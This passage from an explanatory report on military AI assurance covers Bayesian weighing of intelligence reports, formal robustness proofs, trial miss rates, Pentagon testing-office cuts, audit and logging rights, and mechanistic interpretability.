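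For the enemy air-defence battery, experts might put the odds that it has moved at 1 to 4 before any reports arrive. Each report then multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how many times likelier the report is if the battery has moved than if it has not. With factors of 3 for the missing launchers, 2 for the trucks and 2 for the silent radar, and assuming the reports are otherwise independent,

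$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 3$$

which is a probability of 75%. An officer who finds the maintenance schedule can object that the launchers would be missing either way. Their factor drops to 1, and the probability to 50%. That is a far more useful argument to have than one about a paragraph of generated prose.

The diagram has no place for the staff's opinion, but that opinion could still get in when the language model reads the reports, for instance if the model recorded "fuel trucks" as "the battery's fuel trucks". Leonelli considers this translation step the most uncertain part of the framework. The paper's worked example is about eligibility for benefits, which has written rules. The factors for an enemy trying to hide would be guesses, though at least everyone could see them.

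### Proving that small errors cannot change the label

A navy that needs a deep network can still prove some things about it. Take a model with two inputs and the score $2a - b + 0.5$. Its sensors report $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, and either reading may be off by up to 0.1. The score for the reported values is 1.3. It is lowest when $a$ is as small and $b$ as large as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

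$$2(0.5) - 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, \qquad 2(0.7) - 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6$$

If the software labels anything above 0.9 a target, no sensor error within those limits can remove the label. The arithmetic proves this for every case, while a million random trials would only be strong evidence for it.

Saimple, a tool from Numalis, does something similar for whole networks. It encloses every disturbed version of an image in one mathematical shape and pushes that shape through the network layer by layer. In the company's example, the label "runway" is guaranteed if the entire output shape falls on the runway side of the boundary. If part of the shape crosses the boundary, the label is not guaranteed, but this doesn't prove that the network can fail. The shape is deliberately too large, so the part across the boundary may contain no output the network could produce.

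The excess arises when a program tracks the range of each quantity but not how the quantities are related. Suppose a later layer subtracts $2a$ from the score above. The true result is $0.5 - b$, which lies between 0 and 0.2. But the program has only the ranges of the score (1.0 to 1.6) and of $2a$ (1.0 to 1.4). It has to allow for the worst combination, so it reports a range from −0.4 to 0.6, five times as wide as the true one.

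A large network repeats this at thousands of units, and each layer starts from ranges that the previous layer has already widened. More elaborate shapes preserve some of the connections but take more computation. A program can also divide the range of each input and analyse the pieces separately, but halving the range of each of the sixty frequency bands in the old mine-and-rock recordings would create more than a billion billion pieces.

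Proofs for large networks tend to cover only small disturbances. One data point in Numalis's demonstration has a "delta max" of 0.00225. If that is the largest disturbance that leaves the label unchanged, and brightness runs from 0 to 1, it is roughly half of one grey level in an ordinary digital image. Sensor noise may be that small, but a change from rippled sand to mud is larger and hard to describe as a mathematical shape. A proof of stability also does not show that the label is right, since a classifier may consistently mistake a rock for a mine.

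Bounds can make a local explanation more informative. In the two-input model, the score always rises by twice any increase in $a$. A network's slopes vary, but a program can put bounds on them. If a supplier proves that an engine's predicted risk rises by between 0.5 and 1.5 per unit of vibration over the whole range of likely readings, the mechanic knows that lowering vibration by 0.2 will cut the predicted risk by 0.1 to 0.3. Bounds of −4 and 6 would be too wide to show even whether the predicted risk would fall, and a SHAP value could not guarantee that either. Günther and colleagues proved more generally that some explanations become informative once there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

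ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the second part of the international 24029 series, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. ISO/IEC still listed a third part, on statistical methods, as a draft in mid-2026. Numalis calls itself a major contributor to the series, so it sells compliance with standards it helped to write. This is common in engineering and suggests the company knows its subject, but a buyer should still check which disturbances a certificate covers and how large they are.

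### Measured error rates

A commander about to send ships down a searched lane wants to know how many mines the software misses. A heat map cannot supply that number, but a trial can. Here are the results of an invented one:

| Seabed | Mines laid | Mines missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rippled sand | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Mud | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Both | 250 | 26 | 10% |

The overall miss rate of 10% would mislead a commander whose lane is mostly mud. If 80% of the mines there lie on mud and the rest on rippled sand, the software can be expected to miss $0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 3\%$, or about 33%, of them. The commander can send divers over the muddy stretches without knowing why the software misses more mines there.

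Measuring a miss rate reliably takes many test mines. If the software finds all of 20 mines, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would have to find all of 299 mines. Four kinds of seabed, three depths and two sonar settings make 24 combinations, and testing each to that standard would take more than 7,000 mines. The US Navy can now update a model in about six days, so testers have to rely heavily on replaying old recordings through the new version. Those recordings contain only seabeds and mines that have already been surveyed.

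Error rates also stop being useful when a mission takes place outside the tested conditions. Shaya's radar network lost most of its accuracy in new scenes, and averages over the old scenes would not have predicted the drop. Drift alarms can warn a crew that its table of error rates no longer applies, but someone then has to test the system in the new conditions.

An enemy may deliberately change the conditions in which an AI system operates. Kitware (2026) announced in May a two-year, $4 million contract under SABER, a DARPA programme that tests AI-enabled ground vehicles and helicopters against attack. Kitware will develop physical attacks on the systems' sensors and take part in field tests. Such trials can reveal weaknesses that replayed recordings would miss, but they cover only the attacks the testers think of.

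Tests should also include the people who use the software. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance. A detector that finds slightly more mines but doubles the false alarms could slow a crew so much that they clear less of the lane.

### The Pentagon's testing offices

The Pentagon's manual for such trials, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Congress created the office behind it, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 to oversee weapons testing independently of the services that buy the weapons. DOT&E has shrunk sharply since the manual came out. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions the law does not require and to cut its civilian workforce.

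The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also audits federal agencies. The figures in its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at DOT&E in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. A critical letter to Hegseth from two Democratic lawmakers, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives a starting figure of 126, perhaps because it counts posts that GAO's table omits. The 45 posts in January 2026 are about half of 89 and just over a third of 126.

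The number of weapons programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 over the same fiscal year. Staff told GAO that they each oversaw more programmes, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A two-month interruption to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data. These findings concern weapons in general, but software that changes weekly probably needs more testers than a gun.

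Fast-track purchases receive the least scrutiny. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, which cites GAO. Some DOT&E staff fear that the services could choose the fast track to avoid operational tests.

*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts as saving money. Hegseth's order put the savings at more than $300 million a year, and GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. The lawmakers say the Pentagon has produced no analysis to justify the cuts. By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, which leaves outsiders with fewer ways to check a supplier's claims. The office's *2025 Annual Report* had called for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities,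 including those for AI.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is responsible for AI itself and used to report to the deputy defence secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved this officer down a level, under the head of research and engineering, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. That month, its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The services and agencies carry out most of the policy themselves, so these three people do not have to check all 378 uses. But they have little time to notice when a service carries it out badly, and in its January 2026 strategy the Pentagon tells everyone to go faster.

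### Records and the right to inspect them

A trial measures how a system performs over many cases, while an inquiry usually concerns one decision. Rerunning the model on a disputed case requires the exact version, the input after any processing, and settings such as the threshold. Judging the people involved also requires a record of what the screen displayed, which warnings the officer opened, and when they approved the strike. An investigator who has only the model's output cannot tell whether anyone saw a note marking the target as a school.

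Logging a system's recommendations takes little storage. Fifty recommendations a day, at ten megabytes each, come to about 183 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Raw sonar takes far more space, and if a drone is lost at sea, its logs are lost too. Software can make tampering visible by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link, but this doesn't reveal events that were never logged.

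Records are of little use if the supplier can refuse to let anyone run the model. Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that open proprietary systems to trusted government auditors while keeping them closed to competitors. Tall, Mehrens and Evans, lawyers at Faegre Drinker, list clauses that would help: documentation of how the system makes decisions, access to data logs, and audit rights that also bind subcontractors. Access to the logs is probably more useful than the documentation, since a supplier might satisfy a documentation clause with a manual about SHAP values. The contract should also let auditors run each version on inputs they choose. A copy of the model held by a third party would protect the buyer if the supplier closed or was sold, as DarwinAI was.

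Buyers have to settle these rights early, but they find it difficult. Officials working on Maven struggled to work out which data and intellectual-property rights they would need to keep future competition open, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. An auditor may depend on the same rights. The article also cites White House guidance that agencies should run independent tests on data the vendor cannot access. Otherwise a supplier could train its model on the test images and get an excellent score that doesn't show how the model performs on new ones.

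Inspection takes skilled staff, whom the supplier may be trying to hire. Audit rights make it possible to find out what happened, but a defence ministry's auditors report to the ministry, which can classify their findings or delay publishing them, as the Pentagon did after the Minab strike.

### Studying a network's internal calculations

Auditors with full access to a network could also use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a language model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced an internal pattern that stood for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is better evidence than a heat map because it shows that the pattern affected the answer. A tester could similarly look for a pattern that responds to rippled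 sand, suppress it, and see whether the score for "mine" falls. But the researchers got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out parts of the calculation. A tester who showed that one pattern mattered would therefore still be far from ruling out others.

DARPA's explainable AI programme funded an early form of this research at MIT, and Seekr advertises "model attribution" to customers that include defence contractors. Neither is an example of an armed force using the method on a fielded system.

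An armed force would need several of these methods at once, because its own people need different answers.

| Method | Who needs it most | Question it answers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Operator, investigator | What produced this score, and what did the model ignore? | Raw images and free text |
| Formal robustness analysis | Tester | Can errors up to a stated size change this label? | Large networks and large changes |
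| Operational testing | Commander | How often is the system wrong in conditions like these? | Untested conditions |
| Input, version and action logs | Investigator | What did the system receive, and what did people see and do? | Anything nobody recorded |
| Audit rights | Tester, investigator | Does the product do what the supplier promised? | Auditors' skill and independence |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Developer | Which internal pattern contributed to this error? | Parts of the calculation nobody has traced |
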